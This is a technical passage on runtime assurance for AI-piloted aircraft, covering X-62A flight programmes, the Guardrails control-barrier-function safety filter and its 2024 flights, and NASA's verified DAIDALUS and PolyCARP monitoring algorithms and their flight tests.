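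Two public remarks suggest that the AI did well, but neither can be treated as a flight result. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed aircraft in combat and said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether the test took place in flight or in simulation. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the contractor Shield AI, told The War Zone that his company's fighter pilot agent wins 99.9% of its engagements, but he did not specify the opponent or the setting.

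The safety case does not depend on the score, because an agent could lose every fight without breaking a rule or win them all by flying recklessly. The score would still help in judging the safety record, since an agent that avoided close fights would have had fewer chances to break the rules.

### From the Secretary's flight to missile evasion

ACE flights continued in 2024, and in May Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the AI flew him at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed jet. Johns Hopkins APL set up communication links that let the pilots and the ground team follow what was happening. Before the flight, its staff monitored the safety and training rules in the software for possible problems.

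By February 2026 the work had moved beyond dogfights. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* relays Lockheed Martin's claim that an agent it built had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft.

### HAVE HEAT: intercepts with a live sensor

In the December 2022 flights, the agents fought opponents whose positions came from a computer. A real sensor can lose its target or report the target's position late or slightly wrong. The 2025 paper on training environments listed real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A still lacked.

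The Test Pilot School addressed the first of these gaps in April 2026 with a project called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared search and track sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat. An AI agent received the live sensor data and steered the X-62A to intercept an airborne target.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, and DefenseScoop (2026) repeats Lockheed Martin's numbers. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms the live infrared data and the autonomous interception but gives no counts.

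Lockheed Martin built the sensor pod and the agent, so it has an interest in the result. The company calls the intercepts successful and says its AI closed the loop from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". Its release reports 27 intercepts but not how many the team attempted, which a reader would need to know to judge reliability. The release also omits whether the T-38 tried to escape, how accurately the X-62A had to reach its position, and whether a trip or a safety pilot ever interrupted an intercept. It mentions "training" as a stage in developing the agent, which suggests a learned controller, but does not describe the method.

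A live sensor also adds a hazard. An error of one degree in the direction to a target 20 kilometres away misplaces the target by about 350 metres. An agent acting on that error would fly smoothly toward the wrong point without tripping the runtime assurance system. Only a monitor that received the other aircraft's position from a different source could detect the error.

### HAVE HOLIDAYS: outside agents and operator-set limits

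A parallel project in April 2026, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested whether the X-62A could accept components from a wider range of suppliers. Kohler reports that the team integrated a third-party autonomous agent, tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, and added computer chips to process sensor data. Engineers finished the ground tests for this project and HAVE HEAT within three months.

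More detail emerged in October 2026. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a second-hand Ukrainian report that relies on the news site Defense Blog, lists four smaller tests inside HAVE HOLIDAYS:

- HAVE BALLDROP integrated the third-party agent, which came from an Air Force Research Laboratory program called xFACTOR.
- HAVE DREIDEL tested software from the company 3Laws Robotics that should stop an autonomous aircraft from leaving limits set by an operator.
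- HAVE THANKS tested BirdBox, an open software platform that helps sensors recognise targets.
- HAVE SANTA installed IBM's NorthPole chip and used it to run a Lockheed Martin simulation that calculates many flight paths in parallel.

HAVE DREIDEL is the one closest to runtime assurance. Developers had to train the ACE agents to respect a rule and then check whether they had learned it. Separate software can apply a new limit, such as a higher altitude floor, without retraining the agent. This becomes more useful as agents arrive from outside suppliers, because the test team may know little about how those agents were trained.

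Neither Kohler nor InternetUA reports how often the safety software intervened, whether it adjusted or replaced commands, or whether it supervised the third-party agent. The tests show that the Air Force is preparing to add such software to the aircraft, but the published results don't show how well it works.

### New equipment and a second group of aircraft

Both April projects helped prepare for the X-62A's Mission Systems Upgrade, which the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center supports. The next phase will add RTX's PhantomStrike radar, more computing and sensor capacity, and modern data links. The radar could give a collision-avoidance monitor its own measurements of nearby aircraft, as long as the agent did not rely on the same radar.

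The Test Pilot School held a research symposium in August 2026 to identify three research scenarios for X-62A flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028. The school received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA.

The Air Force is also moving AI pilots into more ordinary F-16s through its VENOM program. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling one of these aircraft in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The VENOM equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged and gives the pilot a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement mentions that switch and the pilots who monitor the agents, but no automatic trips like the X-62A's. If VENOM has no equivalent, its pilots will have to catch dangers that the X-62A's equipment would have caught.

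## Blended safety filtering on the X-62A: the Guardrails flights of 2024

A safety trip is poorly suited to tests flown close to a limit, because it disconnects the experimental controller. If an AI pilot had to fly just above an altitude floor for a minute, a trip set at the floor could end the test at the first small dip below it. The team could keep the AI pilot well above the floor, but would then learn little about how it flies close to it.

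Singletary and colleagues developed the Guardrails filter to let an aircraft fly near a limit for longer. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre and increases the backup's share as the aircraft nears the limit. In September 2024 the team and the Test Pilot School flew it on the X-62A with a human pilot as the primary controller. To the team's knowledge, these were the first flights of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

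### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a rule about how fast the aircraft may approach that limit. The designer starts with a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a geofence, h could be the distance to the fence. The rule is then

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.) With γ = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 3,000 metres from the fence may approach it at up to 300 m/s, and one 500 metres away at up to 50 m/s. The permitted speed falls to zero at the fence, so an aircraft that always obeys the rule never crosses.

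The function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state within the limit, the aircraft has a command available that satisfies the rule. For a fighter, distance to the fence alone does not meet this condition. An aircraft flying straight at the fence at 200 m/s first breaks the rule 2,000 metres away. With a maximum bank of 60 degrees, its turn radius at that speed is about 2,350 metres, so it is already too late to turn away.

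There is also a mathematical obstacle, because a roll command changes the aircraft's speed toward the fence only after it has changed the bank angle and then the heading. A designer can build a more complicated h that accounts for these steps and respects every limit on the controls, but the work is difficult. Guardrails avoids much of it by simulating an escape in flight.

### The backup turn and the implicit safe set

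In Guardrails, the constraint function h for an altitude floor is the aircraft's height above the floor, and for a ceiling it is the distance below the ceiling. For the geofence, Singletary and colleagues used the aircraft's velocity to convert distance into a time to collision. When several limits apply at once, the filter uses the smallest of their values.

The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. Turning takes the aircraft away from the fence, and holding altitude keeps it between the floor and the ceiling. In a steady level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the aircraft pulls 2 g, turns with a radius of about 2.35 km and takes about 37 seconds to reverse its heading. The team tuned the turn in simulation and from pilots' comments on how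 it felt.

During flight, the onboard computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state to predict a backup trajectory. It finds the smallest value of h along that trajectory and computes a second value that shows whether the turn finishes safely. The lower of the two is h_I, the margin that would remain if the backup took over immediately.

If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft is inside the implicit safe set. The set is "implicit" because nobody calculates its boundary in advance. The computer only works out whether the current state is inside it and how much margin is left.

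Whether an aircraft is inside the implicit safe set depends on its direction of flight as well as its distance from the fence. An aircraft flying straight at the fence from two kilometres away is outside the set, because the 60-degree turn would carry it about 350 metres past the fence. An aircraft flying parallel to the fence only 200 metres away can be inside the set, because its backup turn leads away from the fence from the start. A pilot can therefore fly along a boundary for a long time without reducing the safety margin.

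The backup turn works only if the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. A fighter in a dogfight may well be inverted, so a filter for AI pilots in air combat would need a backup that can also roll the aircraft upright.

### Blending the commands

The filter combines the two commands as a weighted average:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup

Here u stands for the commanded load factor and roll rate. The weight λ depends on the predicted margin:

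λ = exp(−β·max(0, h_I))

The pilot has full control at λ = 0, and the backup has full control at λ = 1. The constant β sets how close to the boundary the aircraft gets before the backup has much influence.

As an example, suppose the aircraft flies straight at a geofence at 200 m/s and β is 0.5 per second. This value is illustrative, not the X-62A's setting. The margin h_I is the distance that the 60-degree turn would leave to the fence, divided by the aircraft's speed. Ignoring the time needed to roll into the turn, the weights are:

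| Distance to fence | Distance left by backup turn | h_I | λ | Pilot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.35 km | 2.0 km | 10 s | 0.007 | 99.3% |
| 3.35 km | 1.0 km | 5 s | 0.08 | 92% |
| 2.75 km | 0.4 km | 2 s | 0.37 | 63% |
| 2.35 km | 0 km | 0 s | 1 | 0% |

Suppose at the two-second point the pilot commands a left roll of 20 degrees per second, and the backup commands a right roll at the same rate. The aircraft then receives a command to roll left at about 5 degrees per second. A little closer to the boundary, at λ = 0.5, the two commands cancel.

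The blend can keep the aircraft inside the safe set even though the pilot retains some control until the boundary. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. To leave the set, the aircraft would first have to reach the boundary, where h_I is zero. There λ is 1, so the aircraft receives only the backup's command, which keeps it inside. The blend also respects the control limits, because a weighted average of two permitted commands lies between them.

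Singletary, Swann and colleagues had already used the method to keep a small racing drone inside a geofence at speeds above 100 km/h (*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, 2022). A human flew the drone by remote control, and the filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller.

Such a small computer was enough because the blend needs no optimiser. An optimising filter that uses the same predicted trajectory must calculate how each point on it would shift if the aircraft's current state were slightly different. According to van Wijk and colleagues, this means solving n + n² differential equations per time step for a model with n state variables. The Guardrails aircraft model has eight, so an optimising filter would solve 72 equations per step, compared with eight for the blend.

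But the blend is less selective than an optimising filter, because the weight λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command. At any given moment, the blend weakens a harmless command as much as a dangerous one. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge in their drone work that an optimising filter allows faster movement along a boundary.

### The September 2024 flights

The team flew Guardrails five times between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points. They tested the limits one at a time and then in combination. The pilot had instructions to try to break the limits.

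The first tests limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g, but the filter never commanded more than the limit. Guardrails used clamping, which means it held the load-factor command within the permitted range, and did not use the backup turn or the blend.

For the altitude tests, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The aircraft started just below 21,000 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between the two. Singletary and colleagues report that λ remained below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot pitched down from the ceiling, λ fell quickly to zero and the pilot regained full control.

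The geofence test gave the pilot much less freedom. The aircraft first flew straight at the fence, and after about 25 seconds the filter's commands began to differ strongly from the pilot's. The filter banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. For roughly the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded aggressive rolls toward the fence, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft barely rolled. The filter was acting much like a switch, with the backup in nearly complete control. Unlike a safety trip, Guardrails could keep the aircraft beside the fence and return control gradually.

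The team then combined the fence with the altitude floor. The pilot flew toward the fence with the nose about five degrees down, so that the aircraft would approach both limits together. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g to turn it away and stop the descent. The pilot took over about 40 seconds after the intervention began, which ended the test. Singletary and colleagues do not explain why the pilot took over then.

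The final tests also applied the load-factor limit. In one, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to bring it parallel to the fence, then resisted the pilot's attempts to turn back toward it for about 30 seconds. After the pilot flew away from the fence, the filter returned control. The pilot then rolled to 75 degrees in the other direction and turned hard toward the fence again with the nose dropping. Guardrails had to turn the aircraft away just as it reached the altitude floor. The filter allowed the pilot to pull up but capped the command at 4 g.

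Meeting one of these limits leaves little margin for the others. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, so the aircraft was almost at its 4 g load limit. A steeper bank would turn it away from the fence faster, but it would then need more than 4 g to hold altitude.

In the longest test described, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed on the permitted side of the fence and above the floor, though the measured load factor slightly exceeded its limit.

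### The claim of full success

Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed limits at all 14 test points. Their measurements support this for altitude and position but not strictly for load factor, which exceeded its limits by fractions of a g.

The overshoots happened because the filter limited the commanded load factor instead of the load factor itself. In the aircraft model, the load factor approaches its commanded value gradually and never passes it, so a 4 g limit on the command would be enough, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way. A lower command limit would allow for small overshoots. For example, if the load factor exceeds the command by up to 0.3 g, limiting the command to 3.7 g would keep the measured value at or below 4 g.

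An overshoot of this size is unlikely to matter much when the limit is 4 g and the F-16 can withstand about 9 g. It matters more as evidence that the guarantee depends on an accurate model. The filter applied its rule correctly, but the aircraft still exceeded the limit because the model was wrong about how the aircraft responds.

The filter uses the same model to keep the aircraft from crossing the fence or the floor. The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores angle of attack, sideslip and wind. Ignoring wind could matter near a geofence. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft flying straight at the fence needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. In that time, a 20 m/s wind blowing toward the fence would carry the aircraft about 370 metres farther than the model predicts. The filter would correct part of this error by starting each new prediction from the aircraft's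 measured position, but each prediction would still leave out future drift.

The model also assumes constant speed during the backup turn. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests limiting angle of attack and pitch angle to address this. Hard turns create drag, and a slower aircraft has less lift available. If an aircraft can just reach 4 g at 200 m/s, it can reach only about 2.25 g at 150 m/s, because maximum lift varies with the square of speed. It could then no longer fly the level turn at 75 degrees of bank that the prediction assumed.

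Singletary and colleagues argue that simplified models can still provide practical safety, citing theory on such models and tests of even simpler ones on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. The flights add evidence that this holds for the X-62A in the conditions of those two weeks, but they do not establish how much wind or speed loss the filter can tolerate.

#### Bouncing near the floor

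While the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently for about 50 seconds. As it sank, λ rose and the backup pulled it up. The extra height then reduced λ, which gave the pilot enough control to push it down again.

The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the floor, for instance with a smaller β. They chose not to because they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control there. A smaller β would also make the filter act earlier, and they already considered the filter somewhat conservative because it became active relatively far from the floor.

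Van Wijk and colleagues propose a filter to avoid this trade-off. It still mixes the primary controller's command with the backup's, but it calculates the smallest backup share that satisfies the barrier rule along the predicted trajectory. If the primary controller's command is already safe, the backup's share is zero, however close the aircraft is to the boundary. They compared the new filter with the older blend on a simple simulated vehicle whose primary controller accelerated toward a boundary while the backup braked. The older blend oscillated at the boundary, but the new filter did not.

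The drone team had found the opposite in a separate simulation of a pendulum, where the optimising filter oscillated with aggressive settings and the blend did not. Whether a filter oscillates probably depends on the vehicle and the tuning as well as the type of filter. The new filter has so far run only in simulations, including one of a fixed-wing aircraft.

#### A human in place of an AI pilot

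Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for human and AI pilots, but in these flights it supervised only a human. In theory this makes little difference, because the proof requires only that the primary controller's commands do not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly, and a neural network can meet that condition.

The deliberate attacks were also a demanding test, because an AI pilot that respected its training rules would probably push against a fence less persistently than this pilot did. But a network could reverse its roll command many times a second, which a human arm cannot do. Rapid reversals would test the model of the aircraft's response to commands, which had already proved inaccurate in the load-factor tests. A network might also react badly to the filter, because the aircraft would stop responding as it did in training.

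Singletary has a commercial interest in the method because he is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, the company behind the HAVE DREIDEL software.

### A neural network under a related filter

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* tests a filter that comes closer to supervising an AI pilot, but only in simulation. The filter outputs the command closest to the primary controller's that still satisfies the barrier rule. The team, which included two of the Guardrails researchers, built the rule into a simple model of aircraft motion and derived a formula for this command, so the computer would not have to search for it in flight.

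The team's first barrier function combined the distance to a hazard with the speed of approach. It avoided another aircraft by speeding up and climbing, but it could not make the aircraft roll. When the team tested it at a geofence, the filter slowed the aircraft until it stopped in mid-air. This satisfied the rule in the model, but a real aircraft would have stalled long before it stopped.

The team corrected this with a method called backstepping. They first calculated the turn rate that would keep the aircraft safe, then added a penalty to the barrier function for any difference between that rate and the actual one. To reduce the difference, the filter had to roll the aircraft. The new version avoided another aircraft by accelerating, climbing and turning left, then turned right to stay within the geofence.

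They also tried a version that calculated a safe velocity and left the existing flight controller to follow it. This was simpler to design and also avoided both hazards, but it required larger control movements.

The team then used the backstepping version to supervise the neural network on a more detailed model of the X-62A. The network was trained with reinforcement learning to hold a set altitude, heading and speed, a much easier task than dogfighting. The filter changed the network's commands, and the simulated X-62A avoided the other aircraft.

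The simulator also monitored limits such as angle of attack, load factor and the speed of the control surfaces, and would have stopped if the aircraft had exceeded any of them. The filter did not formally enforce those limits, so the team tuned it to keep the aircraft within them. A successful run is therefore weak evidence for other encounters, where the filter might command a turn that the aircraft cannot make. This more detailed simulation did not include the geofence.

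| | Guardrails flights | Simulated X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Human pilot | Neural network |
| Filtering method | Mixes in a backup turn | Finds the nearest command that satisfies the barrier rule |
| Limits tested | Load factor, altitude, geofence | Distance from another aircraft |
| Control limits | Built into the method | Respected through tuning |

The simulation team suggested backup manoeuvres as a future way to guarantee the control limits, and Guardrails uses them this way. But the version flown in 2024 had no collision avoidance. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding an evasive backup manoeuvre and including the distance to the other aircraft in h. Guardrails would then also have to predict the other aircraft's movements, because a turn that leads safely away from a fixed fence could lead into the path of an aircraft turning the same way.

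## DAIDALUS and PolyCARP: verified algorithms for traffic and geofences

The Guardrails filter could keep the X-62A inside a geofence, but it could not avoid other aircraft. NASA's Langley Research Center has written an open-source software library for each task. DAIDALUS (Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) predicts whether an unmanned aircraft will come too close to another aircraft and identifies manoeuvres that would prevent it. PolyCARP (Algorithms for Computations with Polygons) determines whether an aircraft is inside a boundary and whether it is about to cross one.

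The DAIDALUS and PolyCARP libraries do the calculations for a monitor, and a pilot or another program has to act on the results. In NASA's 2016 flight tests of DAIDALUS, human pilots on the ground did this. ICAROUS, NASA's onboard software for small drones, can act on the results without a pilot.

### What "well clear" means

US regulations require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of them. Pilots in a cockpit judge this by eye, while pilots on the ground rely on detect and avoid, which replaces the cockpit view with sensors and software. The software needs an exact definition of "well clear."

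RTCA, a US standards body, provides a definition in its detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365. NASA's *Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)* describes DAIDALUS 1.0 as the standard's reference implementation, which is a working example for manufacturers to compare with their own software. Under the definition for en-route flight, two aircraft are no longer well clear when all of these conditions are true at once:

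- They are within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally, or a measure of the time left before they get that close, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.
- They will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally if both keep flying straight.
- Their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less.

*MALE RPAS INTEGRATION INTO EUROPEAN AIRSPACE*, by Sunil, Theunissen and colleagues, gives the same horizontal distance and time for en-route flight. They tested procedures in a simulator with equipment built to DO-365B. Near airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together, the distance falls to 1,500 feet and the time threshold to zero. The current edition is DO-365C, so a designer would need to check the values against it.

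The definition is meant for larger unmanned aircraft. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) excludes small drones flying below 400 feet. It also records that some members of the committee that wrote the original standard questioned whether the well-clear definition was usable, and whether guidance on regaining separation could replace a dedicated collision avoidance function. They also noted that no formal safety analysis was available to guide the work. The Federal Aviation Administration then commissioned a safety panel to identify when the equipment would be sufficient.

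### Modified tau

The simplest estimate of the time left is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Modified tau instead estimates the time until they come within a chosen distance D:

modified tau = (D² − r²)/(r·ṙ)

Here r is the horizontal range and ṙ is its rate of change, which is negative when the aircraft are closing. D is 4,000 feet. In a head-on encounter with a closing speed of 400 feet per second, the values are:

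| Range | Range divided by closing speed | Modified tau |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 50 s | 48 s |
| 15,000 ft | 37.5 s | 34.8 s |
| 4,000 ft | 10 s | 0 s |

When two aircraft are 15,000 feet apart, modified tau is just below the 35-second threshold. Setting it to exactly 35 seconds and solving for r gives 15,062 feet, so aircraft at similar altitudes stop being well clear when they are almost two and a half nautical miles apart.

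Modified tau is more useful when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. If they are 4,500 feet apart and closing at 20 feet per second, the simple estimate is 225 seconds, which seems like plenty of time, but modified tau is only 47 seconds because the aircraft are already close to the 4,000-foot limit. They lose well clear at about 4,365 feet. The protected region therefore grows with closing speed but never shrinks below 4,000 feet.

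### Detection and alerts

DAIDALUS receives the position and velocity of its own aircraft and of each nearby aircraft, usually about once a second. It extends both paths in straight lines and calculates when, if ever, they will meet all the conditions for losing well clear. It then assigns one of three alert levels:

1. A preventive alert warns of traffic that is close in altitude but still outside the 450-foot limit. In the 2016 tests, it covered differences of 450 to 700 feet.
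2. A corrective alert warns that the aircraft will lose well clear unless something changes. The pilot has time to assess the traffic and agree on a manoeuvre with air traffic control.
3. A warning alert calls for an immediate manoeuvre.

The draft standard used in 2016 required a corrective alert at least 20 seconds before loss of well clear and a warning at least 15 seconds before. It also set maximum times of 75 and 55 seconds, respectively, because earlier alerts would often be for traffic that was going to pass safely.

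The test team set DAIDALUS to give corrective alerts at 40 seconds and warnings at 20 seconds, which left some margin for sensor errors. In the head-on example, the corrective alert would come at a range of about 31,000 feet and the warning at about 23,000 feet.

### Bands and recovery guidance

After an alert, the pilot needs to know which way to turn. For each possible heading, DAIDALUS simulates the aircraft turning to it at a set rate while the other aircraft flies straight on. Neighbouring headings that would lead to a loss of well clear form a "band", which the display marks as a range to avoid. DAIDALUS calculates similar bands for horizontal speed, vertical speed and altitude.

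The turn rate set in the software has to match the aircraft's. The supplied configurations include rates of 1.5 and 3 degrees per second, at which a 42-degree turn takes 28 or 14 seconds. If the software were set to the faster rate for an aircraft that can only turn at the slower one, it would mark some unsafe headings as clear.

DAIDALUS also calculates the conflict-free manoeuvre closest to the aircraft's current motion. An automatic system could use this manoeuvre to filter a primary controller's commands.

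When every available heading leads to a loss of well clear, or the aircraft have already lost it, DAIDALUS calculates recovery bands, which mark manoeuvres that would restore separation. The pilot steers into these bands instead of away from them. One display from the 2016 tests showed amber bands from 255 degrees through north to 84 degrees, and green recovery bands over the remaining headings.

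According to NASA's user guide, when no manoeuvre keeps the desired recovery distance, DAIDALUS reduces the distance by a set factor and searches again. It repeats this until it finds a manoeuvre or reaches the much smaller volume that defines a near mid-air collision. With a starting distance of 4,000 feet and an illustrative factor of 0.8, it would try 3,200 feet and then 2,560. If it still finds nothing, it offers no recovery manoeuvre.

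### Testing whether a point is inside a polygon

A geofence in PolyCARP is a polygon on the map with a minimum and a maximum altitude. PolyCARP compares the aircraft's altitude with these limits. To check the aircraft's horizontal position, it calculates a winding number, which is the number of times the boundary goes around the aircraft.

The algorithm first shifts the map so that the aircraft is at the origin and the axes divide the map into four quadrants. It then follows the polygon's edges in order, keeping a running total. An edge that crosses one axis anticlockwise adds 1, and one that crosses clockwise subtracts 1. An edge between opposite quadrants adds or subtracts 2, and an edge within one quadrant adds nothing. The aircraft is outside the polygon if the total is zero and inside otherwise.

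For example, take a square with corners at (0,0), (4,0), (4,4) and (0,4):

| Edge | Aircraft at (1,1) | Aircraft at (5,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | +1 | 0 |
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Top | +1 | 0 |
| Left | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 4: inside | 0: outside |

A geofence monitor also has to predict crossings. Calculating when the drone's straight path meets each edge is more reliable than testing its predicted position every second, because the calculation covers the whole path. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves 20 metres between tests, so it could cut across a corner of a forbidden area and be outside at both tests.

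According to NASA's *PolyCARP* page, the library also covers ways to avoid a polygon (resolution) and to get back to the permitted side of its boundary (recovery). The polygons can move, so the same methods can steer an aircraft around a storm.

#### How rounding gives a wrong answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the results of calculations. The error is usually tiny, but a polygon test depends on whether certain values are above or below zero, so even a tiny error can change the answer.

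Moscato, Titolo and colleagues describe such a case in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*. One edge of their polygon runs from (1,1) to (3,2), and the aircraft is at about (2.0000000000000002, 1.5), just outside it. With exact arithmetic, the edge contributes −2 and the total is 0, which correctly places the aircraft outside. The computer rounds away the last digit, so the aircraft appears to lie exactly on the edge. The edge then contributes +2, the total becomes 4, and the program places the aircraft inside.

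If the coordinates are in metres, this aircraft is outside by less than the width of an atom, so the error has no practical importance. A wrong answer far from the boundary would be much more serious. Moscato and colleagues found that rounding can change a single edge's contribution even when the aircraft is far away. They suspect that an error on another edge cancels it, but they know of no proof.

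PolyCARP had dealt with rounding by treating a strip around the boundary as uncertain. Moscato and colleagues changed the program to return a warning whenever rounding could affect a decision. The new version checks whether a value is above zero by more than the largest possible rounding error, rather than just above zero. For coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, the rounding error in the subtraction that shifts the map is less than four trillionths of a unit, so warnings should be very rare. A system that uses the program still needs a way to handle them, such as treating the aircraft as outside the boundary.

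### What the proofs cover

NASA reports that its researchers verified the DAIDALUS algorithms in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They had also used PVS to study the well-clear definition itself, and proved three properties for a family of possible definitions:

- Both aircraft always reach the same conclusion about whether they are well clear.
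- If both fly straight, they lose well clear at most once, so a perfect system would not see the conflict end and then begin again.
- With suitable thresholds, well clear covers the whole region in which TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, would tell a pilot to climb or descend.

These properties helped a government and research panel reject two of the three definitions it was considering. But meeting all of the properties also depends on the thresholds, and those flown in 2016 did not meet them all at every altitude. Between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, TCAS uses a distance of 0.8 nautical miles and an altitude difference of 600 feet, while the well-clear values were about 0.66 nautical miles and 450 feet. TCAS could therefore tell a pilot to manoeuvre while the aircraft were still well clear.

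The proofs apply to algorithms that use exact numbers, and a programmer could still make a mistake when turning them into Java or C++. *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes how NASA compared the behaviour of the code with that of the verified algorithms for DAIDALUS, PolyCARP and ICAROUS. Such comparisons can find many mistakes, but only in the cases that the developers try.

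Moscato and colleagues went further for PolyCARP's polygon test. Their tools generated C code from the PVS algorithm, along with a list of statements that had to be true for the code to be correct. They proved those statements in PVS, so whenever the C program gives an answer instead of a warning, the answer matches the one from exact arithmetic.

NASA proved that the exact algorithm always agrees with another polygon algorithm, but not that it matches the geometric meaning of "inside". Moscato and colleagues explain that proving the latter would require a formal treatment of difficult results in topology. Both algorithms are well known, so they seem unlikely to share an error. Titolo also lists a later paper that addresses the rounding problem for well clear, the calculation at the centre of DAIDALUS, with a provably correct implementation.

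#### What stays assumed

Like any monitor, both libraries need correct inputs. DAIDALUS does not filter or combine sensor data, so another program has to turn radar and radio measurements into a reliable position and velocity for each aircraft. PolyCARP needs an accurate position, and a five-metre navigation error affects a geofence check far more than any of the rounding errors above.

DAIDALUS also assumes that other aircraft keep flying straight. If an aircraft is flying parallel to the drone at the same speed, 12,000 feet away, DAIDALUS predicts no conflict. If that aircraft then turns onto a collision course and closes at 300 feet per second, modified tau is already 35.6 seconds, and the two lose well clear about half a second later. The alerts would be late even though the software had worked exactly as proved.

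### Flight Test 4

NASA tested these assumptions in flight in 2016 at Edwards, California. NASA's *Two Month UAS Flight Test Series Concludes* reports 19 flights between 26 April and 30 June, with over 260 scripted encounters. The unmanned aircraft was Ikhana, NASA's version of the MQ-9, and crewed aircraft acted as conflicting traffic. Ikhana later flew in public airspace without a chase aircraft.

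Human pilots controlled Ikhana from the ground. In the DAIDALUS encounters, the software only advised them, so in runtime assurance terms it was a monitor that could not intervene. Some of the 260 encounters tested other detect-and-avoid software rather than DAIDALUS.

NASA announced that the algorithms successfully produced precise alerts. *DAIDALUS Observations From UAS Integration in the NAS Project Flight Test 4* (Vincent and Tsakpinis, 2016) gives a more mixed account of 17 encounters. In eight of them, Ikhana's pilots ignored the alerts so the team could measure how long before the loss of well clear each one came. The aircraft kept a planned vertical separation of 300 feet for safety.

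All six corrective alerts that the team could score met the 20-second minimum, and they came 39.4 seconds ahead on average. Warnings did worse. Of the seven that the team could score, four met the 15-second minimum and three were late:

| Encounter | Direction of traffic | ADS-B data used | Warning time | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | From the side | Yes | 6.4 s | One aircraft was turning |
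| 78 | Head-on | No | 10.2 s | Wrong vertical speed |
| 79 | 45 degrees off the nose | No | 12.8 s | Wrong vertical speed |

ADS-B is a radio system that broadcasts an aircraft's position and velocity. When Ikhana had ADS-B data, four of five warnings were on time. When it relied on radar and TCAS signals instead, both of the warnings that the team could score were late. The sample is tiny, but the two late warnings were probably not due to chance, given their cause.

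In encounter 79, the sensors steadily placed the other aircraft about 400 feet above Ikhana, but their estimate of its vertical speed changed from a descent to a climb. DAIDALUS predicted that the aircraft would soon be more than 450 feet above, so it cancelled the corrective alert for about six seconds. An estimated climb of only 100 feet per minute would add the missing 50 feet in half a minute. The same thing happened in encounter 78, where the alert stopped for 15 seconds.

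Encounter 75 violated the assumption of straight flight. Vincent and Tsakpinis attribute the problem to Ikhana's wandering heading in one passage and to the other aircraft's shallow turns in another. Either could have caused the late warning. The recovery bands also disappeared for a time because the software calculated that every heading would break the distance limit. A later version of DAIDALUS reduces that limit during recovery.

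#### Encounters in which the aircraft manoeuvred

In five other encounters, the crewed aircraft accelerated by about 50 knots and Ikhana's pilot used the bands to avoid it. The team enlarged the well-clear distance to one nautical mile for these tests. Ikhana lost well clear in two of the five encounters, with closest approaches of 0.97 and 0.94 nautical miles.

In the best of the five, the pilot turned 42 degrees about four seconds after the warning, passed safely and returned to course without another alert. In one of the failures, DAIDALUS gave no corrective alert, and its warning came only 11.8 seconds before the loss of well clear. The sensors had reported two tracks for the same aircraft, and a false jump in its reported speed later contributed to a second loss.

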